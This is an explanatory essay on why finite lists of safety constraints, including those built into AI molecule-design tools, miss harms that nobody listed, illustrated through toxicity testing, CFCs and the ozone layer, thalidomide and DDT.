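# Why lists of safety constraints miss unlisted harms: lessons from chemical regulation for AI-generated designs

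## Safety lists, side constraints and harm pathways

A safety list is a finite set of named tests and limits that a new substance, device or design must pass before anyone makes or sells it in quantity. Regulators rely on such lists for chemicals, and engineers now write them into artificial intelligence (AI) systems that design molecules. But a list covers only the dangers somebody thought to include. Chlorofluorocarbons, for decades the standard refrigerant gases, met every safety requirement of their day and then damaged the ozone layer by a route that no requirement covered. What is the most harm a design can do if it satisfies every item on a finite list? This question matters more as AI systems propose designs by the million.

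A *novel artifact* is a substance, device or design with no record of use at scale. An *enumerated constraint* is one item on a finite list of named properties that an artifact must have or lack. A *specification* is the full set of stated goals and constraints that a designer, human or AI, must satisfy.

### What a toxicity test measures

Before a laboratory tests a chemical, it chooses an *endpoint* (the specific effect it will measure), a test organism, a dose, a duration and a pass mark. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, maintains about 150 agreed test methods, according to its *Test No. 423*. One of them, *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001), is a routine check of whether a single swallowed dose of a substance poisons an animal.

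The laboratory uses healthy rats 8 to 12 weeks old, normally females that are not pregnant and have never given birth. Staff withhold food overnight, then give each rat a single dose through a tube into the stomach. The dose is 5, 50, 300 or 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A preliminary study on one animal at a time finds the right dose for the main study, which uses five animals per dose. Staff watch the animals for 14 days and weigh them at least weekly. They then kill the survivors and open every body to look for visible damage.

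The test results place a substance on the Globally Harmonised System, an international scale that runs from Category 1 (the most toxic) to Category 5. At 2,000 milligrams, two or more deaths put the substance in Category 4. One death, or clear signs of poisoning without any deaths, puts it in Category 5. If no animal shows any effect, the substance goes in Category 5 or is not classified. The test relies on clear signs of poisoning rather than death, the endpoint in older methods, so the animals suffer less.

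Suppose a substance leaves all five rats healthy at 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. By body weight, that dose would be 140 grams for a 70-kilogram person, so the result is evidence that one accidental swallow will not quickly poison a healthy adult. The sample is small even for this narrow claim. If the dose killed three rats in ten on average, all five would still survive about 17 per cent of the time. The result is no evidence about a small daily dose over twenty years, about a pregnant animal and its young, or about what the substance does once it has drained into a river. The OECD tells laboratories to watch for longer than 14 days when poisoning comes on late, but this depends on someone noticing a sign of it first. Other methods in the collection cover some of these gaps, each with its own endpoint, organism, dose, duration and pass mark.

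### Hazard, risk and the routes that harm can take

What the rats reveal is a hazard. In EFSA's *hazard*, a glossary entry of the European Food Safety Authority, a *hazard* is a substance or activity with the potential to cause adverse effects, while a *risk* is the likelihood that the harm will occur under specific conditions. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) explains the difference with an animal, in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. A tiger can always injure people. Behind the fence of a zoo enclosure it poses little risk, and in the wild it poses a great deal. The European Environment Agency (EEA), in *Chemical pollution*, gives the relation as a product:

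Risk = Hazard × Exposure

A mildly hazardous chemical that reaches everybody may carry more risk than a very hazardous one that never leaves a closed system.

Risk assessors at the BfR identify a hazard, characterise the damage it can do, estimate exposure, and combine the results into a judgement about risk. A hazard missed in the first step never reaches the other three, however carefully the assessors carry them out.

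A *harm pathway* is the causal chain from an artifact's release or use to a particular damage. The oral toxicity test covers one such chain, from the mouth through the gut to the organs, over two weeks. An *unlisted harm* is damage through a pathway that no item on the safety list tests for or blocks. Blocking a harm does not require testing for it. The tiger's enclosure prevents bites, blows and injuries that no zookeeper has listed, because it limits exposure to the tiger. Some chemical rules aim for a similar effect, such as the hazard classes that regulators use to restrict whole families of related substances.

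How much an unlisted harm matters depends on the artifact's *reach*, meaning how far its effects can spread, how long they can last and how many copies of it there can be. A bad batch of glue in one workshop has little reach, while a gas that factories make by the million tonnes and that drifts across borders for a century has a great deal. By the time anyone notices the damage from such a gas, most of it is already in the atmosphere.

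### How an AI design tool uses a list

Items on a safety list usually work as *side constraints*. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of breaking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example that A may not kill B even to stop W from killing three other people. In design, a side constraint rules out certain options, however well they would perform.

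An AI design tool typically proposes many candidates, scores them on predicted performance, and discards those that fail named filters. *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (MIT News, 2025) describes a project that generated more than 36 million possible compounds. In one branch, the researchers began with about 45 million chemical fragments and kept nearly 4 million that a model predicted to be active against gonorrhoea. They then removed fragments that were predicted to be toxic to human cells, had chemical liabilities or resembled existing antibiotics, which left about 1 million.

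The structure is that of a constrained optimisation problem. With x standing for a candidate design:

maximise f(x) subject to g₁(x) ≤ c₁, …, gₘ(x) ≤ cₘ

Here f is performance, each g is a measured or predicted property, each c is the limit on that property, and m is the number of items on the list. (An "at least" requirement fits the same form with the signs reversed.) An unlisted harm is another function, h(x), that is not in the problem. The search does not favor candidates with low h(x), and no filter removes a candidate because its h(x) is high.

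Refgen, a language model that writes out molecules as strings of characters, makes the formula concrete. Its developers, Goldszal, Calanzone and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models*, trained it to propose new refrigerants. They then kept only candidates that met a short list of conditions:

- a coefficient of performance (cooling delivered per unit of work) above 5
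- a critical temperature between 320 and 420 kelvin
- a lower flammability limit above 0.1 kilograms per cubic metre
- a global warming potential below 10, where carbon dioxide scores 1
- neither of two chemical groups that earlier researchers had linked to instability or toxicity

Out of 1,024,000 generated molecules, 894 distinct ones qualified.

Warming potential had two roles in this work. During training, it was one term in a weighted sum, with 5 per cent of the weight against 40 per cent for cooling performance, so a molecule could trade off a poor climate score against good cooling. The limit of 10 became a side constraint in Nozick's sense only at the final selection. A specification that "includes" a safety property may treat it either way, and outsiders can easily miss the difference.

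Refgen lacked several safety checks. It has no predictor of toxicity, because expert panels set exposure limits for refrigerants one molecule at a time and, as Goldszal and colleagues explain, no clear formula exists. Neither the training reward nor the final conditions include ozone depletion, though this doesn't show that any candidate would damage ozone. The team also set no constraint on PFAS, a large group of highly fluorinated and very persistent chemicals, and later found that only about 20 per cent of the generated molecules were not PFAS. Earlier in the project, the model had drifted towards molecules with unpaired electrons, which scored well but would be very unstable in practice, so the team added a check. Repair took little effort because chemists already had a name for each of these problems and no one had yet made any of the molecules.

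What goes on a safety list can depend on human judgment and on what is convenient to compute. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCION, a system of AI agents for running research projects, in which human scientists set the thresholds for toxicity and biosafety while the agents do much of the searching. *MolDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design molecules, draws on 30 published filters and keeps to ones that software can compute from 15 chemical properties. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs answers a computer can check, but the same rule applied to a safety list would leave out every harm without a ready formula, as happened with toxicity in Refgen.

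### Mismeasured harms and ignored harms

A product can pass its safety tests and still cause a harm that was on the list, because the tests measured that harm poorly. Franz and Erichson (2026) studied this failure in drug design in *The Dose Makes the Poison*. They took 21,000 molecules from three AI pipelines, all aimed at the enzyme PARP1, and applied a conventional set of filters, which 2,225 molecules passed. They then used a scoring formula to shortlist 60. The formula already accounted for two known dangers: interference with hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage is associated with irregular heartbeat, and with PARP2, a related enzyme whose inhibition can contribute to blood toxicity.

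The formula left out dose. Franz and Erichson simulated how much of each drug a patient would have to take and how much would end up in the blood. Seven molecules could not reach a useful concentration. Of the other 53, 15 exceeded at least one of the two safety thresholds at the dose they would need, 37 were too uncertain to classify, and one stayed within both thresholds. One of the molecules over the hERG threshold had looked safe on the original score, which gave it only an 8 per cent probability of hERG activity. The simulations have large errors of their own, but the failure was clearly one of measurement, because both dangers were on the list and better measurement would have detected them.

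Sometimes people know about a harm and let it happen. The EEA's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) reports that in most of the case histories in its two volumes, early warnings existed but no one took preventive action. Its examples include lead in petrol and tobacco smoke. The editors chose cases for what they could teach, so the collection cannot show how often harms are ignored rather than unforeseen. It does show that a longer list would have done little for many victims, because people had not acted on what they already knew.

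Unlisted harms need a different response, because more precise instruments do not help if none of them measures the relevant pathway, and there is no warning to heed. But a harm can be missing from one list and still be well known. Ozone depletion is missing from Refgen's conditions, but every atmospheric chemist knows about it, so a colleague could quickly add it. The difficult cases are pathways that are missing because nobody knows about them. The EEA's first lesson is to respond to "ignorance, as well as uncertainty and risk", and these cases are examples of ignorance, because people cannot assign a probability to an outcome they have not thought of.

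### What a pass can support

Three claims about a novel artifact sound alike and differ a good deal in strength.

"It passed every test" means that, for each item on the list, the measured g(x) was at or below its limit c.

Saying that something has "no known harm" describes only what people have found so far, so the claim is easy to make where nobody has looked. The EEA puts the number of synthetic chemicals on the market at about 100,000. It estimates that robust information exists for about 500 of them, and that there is hardly any information on hazards or exposures for around 70,000, so many of those have no known harm. Something can also pass every test on a safety list and still have a known harm, because the list may omit a danger that people already know about.

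"Its harm is bounded" means that total damage, through every pathway whether listed or not, cannot exceed some ceiling B. Inferring this from a set of passed tests requires the further premise that every route to damage greater than B runs through some property on the list, and that the limit on that property is tight enough to prevent such damage. A chemist can defend this premise for a gram of new solvent in a sealed flask from the quantity alone. For a substance with wide reach, defending it requires knowing what the substance will do in air, soil, water and living tissue for as long as it lasts.

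Designers easily move from the weak claim to the strong one. *VALID-Mol* (2025), which describes another molecule-design system, plans to add predictors of specific toxic effects, such as mutagenicity and hERG inhibition, as hard constraints "to actively prevent the generation of potentially harmful compounds". Such constraints would remove only the compounds that the predictors flag for those effects. Franz and Erichson are more careful, stating that a place in their best category does not establish that a molecule is free from other toxicities.

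A list of safety constraints can lower expected harm without guaranteeing a limit on the worst case. In an invented example, one candidate in ten would do a listed harm of 1 unit, and one in ten thousand would do an unlisted harm of 1,000 units. Without a filter, the expected harm per candidate is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 units. A perfect filter for the listed harm halves this to 0.1, which is well worth having, but the worst case is still 1,000 units. The halving also assumes that candidates that pass the filter and score well on performance are no more likely than the rest to carry the unlisted harm.

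## How chlorofluorocarbons passed their tests and damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The two most widely used were CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂). Chemists working for General Motors introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that poisoned people, and the replacements worked well.

### The specification and the search

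A refrigerator cools by evaporating a liquid, the refrigerant, inside a closed loop of pipe, then compressing the vapour back into liquid. If the pipe leaks, the refrigerant escapes into the kitchen. In the 1920s it was usually sulphur dioxide, ammonia or methyl chloride. The first two harm the eyes and lungs, but they smell so strongly that people tend to leave. Methyl chloride is poisonous and flammable, and its sweet smell is so faint that a family could sleep through a leak. Methyl chloride leaks killed several people in Chicago at the end of the decade.

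Charles Kettering ran research at General Motors, which had its own refrigerator business. In his radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime*, he recalled that the refrigerator division asked the chemist Thomas Midgley to take up the problem, and that someone wrote out a set of ideal specifications. The new gas had to meet three side constraints, which were not to burn, poison or irritate, and there was a softer preference that it not be expensive. The gas also needed a boiling point that suited a refrigerator. Kettering did not include this in the list, although he described at length how Midgley's team plotted boiling points.

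The chemists found only a few candidates in published tables and had some objection to each. For a while, they hoped to combine substances so that the bad qualities would cancel out. Fluorine compounds looked promising in theory, but fluorine had a bad reputation "even to a high school chemist", as Kettering put it. The team eventually chose a compound it called F-12, now known as CFC-12.

According to legend, Midgley's team discovered chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants in three days. Giunta (2006) questions this story in *Thomas Midgley, Jr., and the invention of chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants: It ain't necessarily so*. Kettering recalled that the paper search "had gone on for a long time" before it narrowed to one compound. The team began work in 1928, and Midgley announced the result in April 1930. Three days could cover at most one stage of the work, so haste is a poor explanation for what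 the chemists missed.

### What the tests found

Midgley and his colleague Albert Henne tested their first samples on guinea pigs. By Midgley's later account, they had five bottles of one ingredient. The batch made from the first bottle did not harm the guinea pig that breathed it, but the batch made from a second bottle killed its guinea pig. Impurities in the second bottle had produced phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, and only one of the five bottles was free of them. Midgley believed he would have given up if he had opened a different bottle first.

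Thomas Midgley announced CFC-12 at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, where he filled his lungs with the gas and breathed out over a candle, which went out. The US Bureau of Mines then kept dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs in air containing about 20 per cent CFC-12 for most of the day over several weeks. The dogs and monkeys showed some trembling, but the investigators found no lasting injury. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American safety-testing organisation, compared the flammability and toxicity of the common refrigerants. Sulphur dioxide could kill or seriously injure an animal within about five minutes at a concentration of 0.5 to 1 per cent, while CFC-12 caused no apparent injury at 20 per cent over about two hours and did not burn.

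Those findings have held up. A CFC-12 leak in an ordinary kitchen will not poison the household or start a fire, and the switch to this refrigerant surely saved lives.

These tests all examined concentrated gas near its source for minutes to weeks, whereas the ozone layer was damaged by traces of gas about 25 kilometres overhead, decades after release. In 1987, northern hemisphere air contained about 250 parts per trillion of CFC-11. The animals at the Bureau of Mines had breathed a related compound at 800 million times that concentration. High-dose testing makes sense for detecting poisons, which generally do more harm as the dose rises, but it cannot reveal a chemical reaction that takes place only in thin air under intense ultraviolet light.

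The use of the gas also changed. The specification described a fluid for a closed loop of pipe, which would release it only through leaks or when the machine was scrapped. Manufacturers later used CFC-11 and CFC-12 as propellants in aerosol sprays, which release all their gas by design. The gas was the same, so the old test results still applied to anyone nearby, but far more of it now entered the atmosphere.

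### From the kitchen to the stratosphere

F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for working out what happened next. Rowland (1995), in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, began with the three ways in which the lower atmosphere usually disposes of a gas:

- Visible sunlight breaks up coloured molecules, such as green chlorine gas.
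- Rain dissolves highly polar molecules, such as hydrogen chloride, and carries them to the ground.
- Oxidation, often by the hydroxyl radical (a reactive fragment of water, OH), destroys almost any molecule with a bond between carbon and hydrogen.

Sunlight, rain and oxidation can remove gases from the lower atmosphere, but they don't remove CFC-11 or CFC-12. These two gases are colourless, so they don't absorb visible light. They hardly dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out, and they contain no hydrogen for hydroxyl radicals to react with. Rowland's example of a gas that does oxidise is methyl chloride (CH₃Cl), one of the poisonous refrigerants that CFCs replaced. It was far more dangerous in a kitchen, but hydroxyl radicals attack it in the lower atmosphere.

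CFC molecules last long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. Factories and users in the northern hemisphere released about 95 per cent of the CFC-11, yet concentrations in the far south were only about 10 per cent lower, because air takes roughly 15 months to cross between the hemispheres. A typical molecule makes that crossing 20 to 40 times or more before it breaks down.

CFC molecules are eventually destroyed in the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometres up that contains most of the world's ozone (O₃). CFC-11 breaks apart when it absorbs ultraviolet light at wavelengths below 220 nanometres. Oxygen and ozone higher up absorb this light before it can reach the lower air, so they protect the CFCs there. A molecule has to drift at random to 25 or 30 kilometres before it meets such light. CFCs released at the top of the atmosphere would last a few weeks at most.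 Because only a tiny fraction of the molecules are that high at any moment, the average lifetime is about 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12.

When the light reaches them, each molecule loses a chlorine atom:

CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

At that height almost every free chlorine atom reacts with ozone. The product, chlorine monoxide (ClO), then meets a single oxygen atom and gives the chlorine back:

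Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The chlorine atom is a catalyst because it comes out unchanged and can react again. The second reaction also removes an oxygen atom that could have joined an O₂ molecule to make new ozone.

Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. He also says that a chlorine atom at this height is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane. The reaction with methane turns the chlorine into hydrogen chloride (HCl), and if that were permanent, each atom would destroy only about 1,000 ozone molecules. The actual total is about a hundred times larger because other reactions free the chlorine from HCl. The chlorine stops destroying ozone for good only when it sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out.

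One kilogram of CFC-11 contains about 22 moles of chlorine atoms. If each atom destroys 100,000 ozone molecules, together they would remove roughly 100 tonnes of ozone over their time in the stratosphere. The net loss would be smaller because sunlight continuously makes new ozone, but users were releasing about a million tons of CFCs every year.

Thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, especially in the UV-B band between 290 and 320 nanometres, which damages DNA. Measurements at the South Pole in 1991 and 1992 showed 150 per cent more UV-B when ozone fell by half. On one day in October 1993, UV-B at Palmer Station, on the Antarctic Peninsula, was 25 per cent stronger than on San Diego's most intense day of that year. Rowland adds that researchers need to study the biological harm to each species separately, since some may suffer from a season's total exposure and others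 from a single extreme day.

### How chemists found the pathway

The British scientist James Lovelock discovered that CFC-11 was accumulating in the atmosphere by measuring trace gases, not by testing CFCs for safety. He had invented an extremely sensitive detector that responded especially well to CFC-11. He found the gas in the air near his home in western Ireland, and in 1971 he found it in every sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica. The amount in the atmosphere roughly matched all the CFC-11 that industry had ever made. Lovelock and two colleagues published the measurements in 1973 and judged that the gases posed no conceivable hazard.

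The same result led Rowland to ask a chemistry question: where would the molecules end up? The US Atomic Energy Commission, which funded his work on radioactive tracers, let him shift some of that money to the problem. Mario Molina joined him as a postdoctoral researcher later in 1973 and chose the problem from several projects on offer. Neither man had significant experience studying the atmosphere. They worked through the known processes that remove molecules from the air and calculated how fast ultraviolet light would break these ones up, using rates other chemists had already measured in the laboratory. They published their prediction of ozone loss in *Nature* in 1974.

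They drew on research that others had done for different reasons. Earlier in 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had described the chlorine cycle while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Paul Crutzen had worked out a similar cycle for nitrogen oxides in 1970, and Harold Johnston had applied it to supersonic aircraft in 1971.

In 1975 two research groups used balloons to send evacuated containers into the stratosphere and collect air samples. The amounts of CFC-11 at each height agreed closely with calculations from 1974. A sceptic could still argue that some undiscovered process was removing CFCs lower in the atmosphere, so that far less would reach the ozone.

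Chemists could test each proposed removal process for CFCs separately, but they could not know whether they had thought of them all. Rowland's answer was to compare the total amount of CFCs that industry had released with the total still in the air. The difference measures the combined effect of all removal processes, including any that nobody has identified. Concentrations of CFC-11 in the northern hemisphere rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987, as expected of a gas that lasts 50 to 100 years. The lifetimes from this method fell within the ranges that Molina and Rowland had calculated by assuming no important loss in the lower atmosphere. A similar total for harm is much harder to obtain, because there is no single quantity to measure before and after.

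### The surprise over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal loss of ozone above their station at Halley Bay. The October average had been 300 to 320 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead, in the 1960s. In 1984 it was below 200. Satellite data soon showed the same loss across the south polar region. Farman's group had a baseline only because scientists had equipped the station for the International Geophysical Year of 1957 to 1958, before anyone suspected that CFCs were harmful.

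Even the chemists who had predicted ozone depletion did not expect the polar loss. They had expected the strongest effect at 35 to 40 kilometres, because the second step of the cycle above needs single oxygen atoms, which are common at that height. The polar loss occurred in the lower stratosphere, where these atoms are scarce and the cycle barely runs.

Researchers considered whether natural changes in air circulation, natural changes in chemistry, or man-made chlorine had caused the ozone loss over Antarctica. Colder air also briefly looked like a cause, but measurements showed that the cooling came after the ozone loss, because air with less ozone absorbed less sunlight and warmed more slowly in spring. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 showed that man-made chlorine was responsible. On 23 August 1987, a research aircraft flew into the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the air over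 Antarctica in winter. The sun had returned only a few days earlier, and the aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide inside but almost normal ozone. On 16 September, chlorine monoxide was still high, and about two-thirds of the ozone had gone. At the uneven edge of the vortex, ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high.

The explanation involves clouds. Over most of the world, much of the stratosphere's chlorine sits harmlessly in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). In the Antarctic winter the temperature falls to around −80°C, cold enough for clouds to form even in the dry stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles release the stored chlorine in forms that sunlight easily splits:

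HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

H₂O + ClONO₂ → HOCl + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the clouds. This removes the nitrogen dioxide that would otherwise turn chlorine monoxide back into chlorine nitrate. Once the sun returns, chlorine monoxide builds up until its molecules react with one another. In the equations below, M is any nearby molecule that takes up or supplies energy in a collision:

2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

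ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → Cl + ClOO

ClOO + M → Cl + O₂ + M

Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

This second cycle does not need single oxygen atoms. By 1985, ozone depletion had been a recognised danger of CFCs for eleven years, and several countries had restricted aerosol sprays because of it. Ozone depletion was therefore a listed harm, but the best models of it omitted the pathway that did the most visible damage.

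Losses over populated regions were also easy to miss. In 1985, statistical studies of northern measuring stations appeared to show no significant change in ozone. Neil Harris and Rowland then tested each calendar month separately in the long record from Arosa, in the Swiss Alps. Ozone varies much more from year to year in late winter than in late summer, so a single test over the whole record had obscured the trend. They found significant losses in autumn and winter after 1970. A later international panel found winter ozone losses at all 18 northern stations it examined, each of which had at least 22 years of data.

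### If industry had chosen bromine

The damage could have been much worse. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought humanity had been extremely lucky that the chemical industry developed CFCs instead of bromine compounds. He argued in *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995) that bromine compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

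Bromine destroys ozone much as chlorine does, but the compounds that store it are far less stable, so more of it is active at any time and it does not need polar clouds to activate it. Each bromine atom destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. Rowland calls reactions involving bromine from halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals, "exceedingly efficient" at removing ozone.

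Crutzen's scenario assumes that bromine compounds would have sold in similar quantities, which is doubtful because bromine is scarcer and costs more than chlorine. But cost was the only item on Kettering's list that would have counted against them. Halon 1301 (CBrF₃) does not burn and has low toxicity, and some low-temperature refrigeration systems used it. The three safety requirements would not have given a chemist any ozone-related reason to prefer CFC-12.

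### What anyone could have known in 1930

Some of the relevant science already existed. In the 1920s, Gordon Dobson had designed his instrument for measuring ozone from the ground, and in 1930, the year of Midgley's announcement, Sydney Chapman published a theory of how ozone forms in the upper atmosphere. A well-read chemist could have known that the ozone layer existed, that ultraviolet light maintained it, and that CFC-12 was unusually unreactive.

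Chemists in 1930 also lacked the instruments and knowledge to predict the damage. No instrument could detect CFCs at parts per trillion. Stolarski and Cicerone did not describe the chlorine cycle in the stratosphere until 1973, and chemists worked out the reactions on polar clouds only after the ozone hole had appeared. Chemists in 1930 also had no obvious reason to investigate where the gas went, because they would have pictured leaks from a few thousand refrigerators into an immense atmosphere.

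This had changed by the early 1970s. Molina and Rowland reached their prediction within months, largely from published data and with little background in the field. Someone could probably have done the same a few years earlier, but nobody had asked the question.

Whether a longer list would have helped depends on which items were added. If General Motors had included every danger that a careful engineer of 1930 could name, such as corrosion, explosion under pressure, spoiled food, crop damage and slow poisoning of factory workers, CFC-12 would very likely still have passed, and with a longer record of safety. An item on ozone would have caught the problem, but only someone who already suspected that CFC-12 could damage the ozone layer would have written one.

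A requirement that the gas break down in the lower atmosphere within a few years would have excluded CFC-12 without any mention of ozone. Chemists of the time could have exposed the gas to sunlight, water and oxygen and seen that nothing happened, though they did not yet know that the hydroxyl radical helps remove gases from the air. But the rule would have looked arbitrary. CFC-12 was safe to breathe because it did not react easily, and argon, which never breaks down and does no harm in the air, would fail the same test. Refusing CFC-12 in 1930 would also have left people living with methyl chloride, for a benefit that no one could then describe.

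### The Montreal Protocol and the recovery

Governments first acted in the late 1970s, when the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in aerosol sprays. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty of September 1987, required a 50 per cent cut in CFC production by the end of the century. By 1990 the evidence from Antarctica and the northern stations had persuaded producers and many users to accept a complete end to CFCs, and a meeting in London set a deadline of 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, governments brought the deadline forward to 1996 for the main industrial countries and added halons and two chlorinated solvents.

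Shorter-lived substances declined sooner. Methylchloroform, one of those solvents, lasts only about five years in the air because it contains hydrogen that hydroxyl radicals can attack. Its concentration peaked in 1992 and fell soon after. CFC-11 had only levelled off by 1995, and Rowland expected significant amounts of the main CFCs to remain throughout the twenty-first century.

The Ozone Secretariat, the UN body that administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. But levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen only about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 assessment sponsored by WMO and the UN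 Environment Programme projects that, if current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* lists the full text of the next assessment as due at the end of 2026.

The slow fall in chlorine and bromine levels is better evidence that the ozone layer is recovering than the size of the ozone hole in any single year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, NOAA (2026) reported the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season and an ozone low of 105 Dobson units at the South Pole. An unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole this large. Paul Newman, a longtime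 leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

The treaty restricts only named substances, and it exempts those that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this material would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026). Rising feedstock emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

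## Kinds of harm that a test list can miss

CFCs did their damage in the stratosphere, where nobody had tested them. Other products passed their tests and then caused serious harm at ground level, because the tests left out a life stage, a food chain, a species or a breakdown product.

### A missing life stage: thalidomide

Thalidomide is a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal put on sale in November 1957. It was attractive mainly because it seemed safe, while an overdose of the sleeping pills then in use could kill. Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* reports that in the company's tests on mice, 300 milligrams of phenobarbitone (a standard sedative) per kilogram of body weight killed half the animals, while doses of thalidomide above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram killed none. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate smaller daily doses for 30 days. A drug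 that did as well in rats as thalidomide did in mice would easily pass the OECD's acute oral toxicity test.

Even the overdose result was misleading, because thalidomide barely dissolves in water and so the animals had absorbed little of it. The company never measured how much reached their blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the drug's British distributor, later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution and found it highly toxic.

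Nobody tested thalidomide on pregnant animals before doctors gave it to pregnant women, often for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) explains that the drug damages an embryo between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, while the limbs, eyes and ears are forming. A woman could take it then, feel well, and have a child whose hands grew almost directly from the shoulders. Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. As many as 40 per cent of babies with the severe form died in infancy.

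Doctors identified thalidomide as the cause after seeing a rare condition unusually often. In May and June 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered three babies with similar limb defects in five weeks. He had never seen a case before at that hospital, which handled 4,000 births a year, and the mothers' notes had only one drug in common. In Germany the paediatrician Widukind Lenz reached the same conclusion that November, after a longer search. One mother had given him a list of ten drugs that did not include thalidomide, and some women had taken it unknowingly in mixed remedies. The link was also hard to see because the drug caused the defects only during a short part of pregnancy, so women who took it later could have healthy children. The manufacturers withdrew it in Germany and Britain in November 1961, and the epidemic of birth defects ended the following year.

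A suitable test for harm to offspring already existed. Before describing meprobamate, another sedative, in 1954, the pharmacologist Frank Berger had mated rats on the drug and examined their young. Grünenthal maintains that it tested thalidomide to the standards of the time, and Vargesson reports that people still dispute what those tests were.

Tests on pregnant animals would very probably have stopped thalidomide if they had included rabbits. Somers produced limb defects in rabbits within five months of the drug's withdrawal. Tests on rats alone might have shown only small litters, because the embryos more often died and the mother's body reabsorbed them. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* quotes a review of later experiments, on dozens of strains and species, which found that thalidomide caused birth defects "only occasionally". Botting blames many of the negative results on poor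 technique, since thalidomide breaks down in alkaline solutions and rats tend to eat deformed pups before researchers can count them.

The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because questions from Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), delayed approval until news of the birth defects arrived from Europe. Kelsey was worried by reports that the drug damaged adults' nerves. She also noticed that the company proposed it for insomnia in pregnancy but had no data on whether it was safe for that use. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company had meanwhile handed out trial tablets that reached about 20,000 patients, and 17 of the women who had been pregnant reported deformed infants.

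### A missing food chain: DDT

DDT is an insecticide that came into wide use during the Second World War. In the winter of 1943–44, health workers in Naples treated 1.3 million people with it in three weeks and brought a typhus epidemic under control. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Brief Digest of Information on DDT* (1944) called its toxicity to humans "relatively slight". In experiments on dogs, the toxic dose was 0.1 to 0.2 grams per kilogram of body weight, many times what anyone would swallow in sprayed food.

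The digest did recognise a danger to fish, and advised keeping DDT in water below one part in ten million. That limit was far too high: later tests killed half the fish at a few parts per billion, as Buckley reports in *Environmental Effects of DDT*. The digest listed this harm but measured it poorly, whereas it omitted harm through the food chain entirely.

Animals store DDT in their fat and get rid of it slowly, so a predator collects the residues from everything it eats. In the mid-1950s, pest controllers treated Clear Lake in California with DDD, a close relative of DDT, to kill gnats. Researchers later measured these concentrations:

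| Where | DDD, parts per million |
|---|---|
| Lake water, at first | 0.02 |
| Plankton | 10 |
| Fat of plankton-eating fish | 903 |
| Fat of predatory fish | 2,690 |
| Fat of grebes, which eat fish | 2,134 |

The concentration of DDD in the grebes' fat was about 100,000 times that in the water. The concentration across the whole bird would have been lower, because DDD gathers in fat. A test that dosed a bird with lake water would have missed nearly all of the grebes' exposure.

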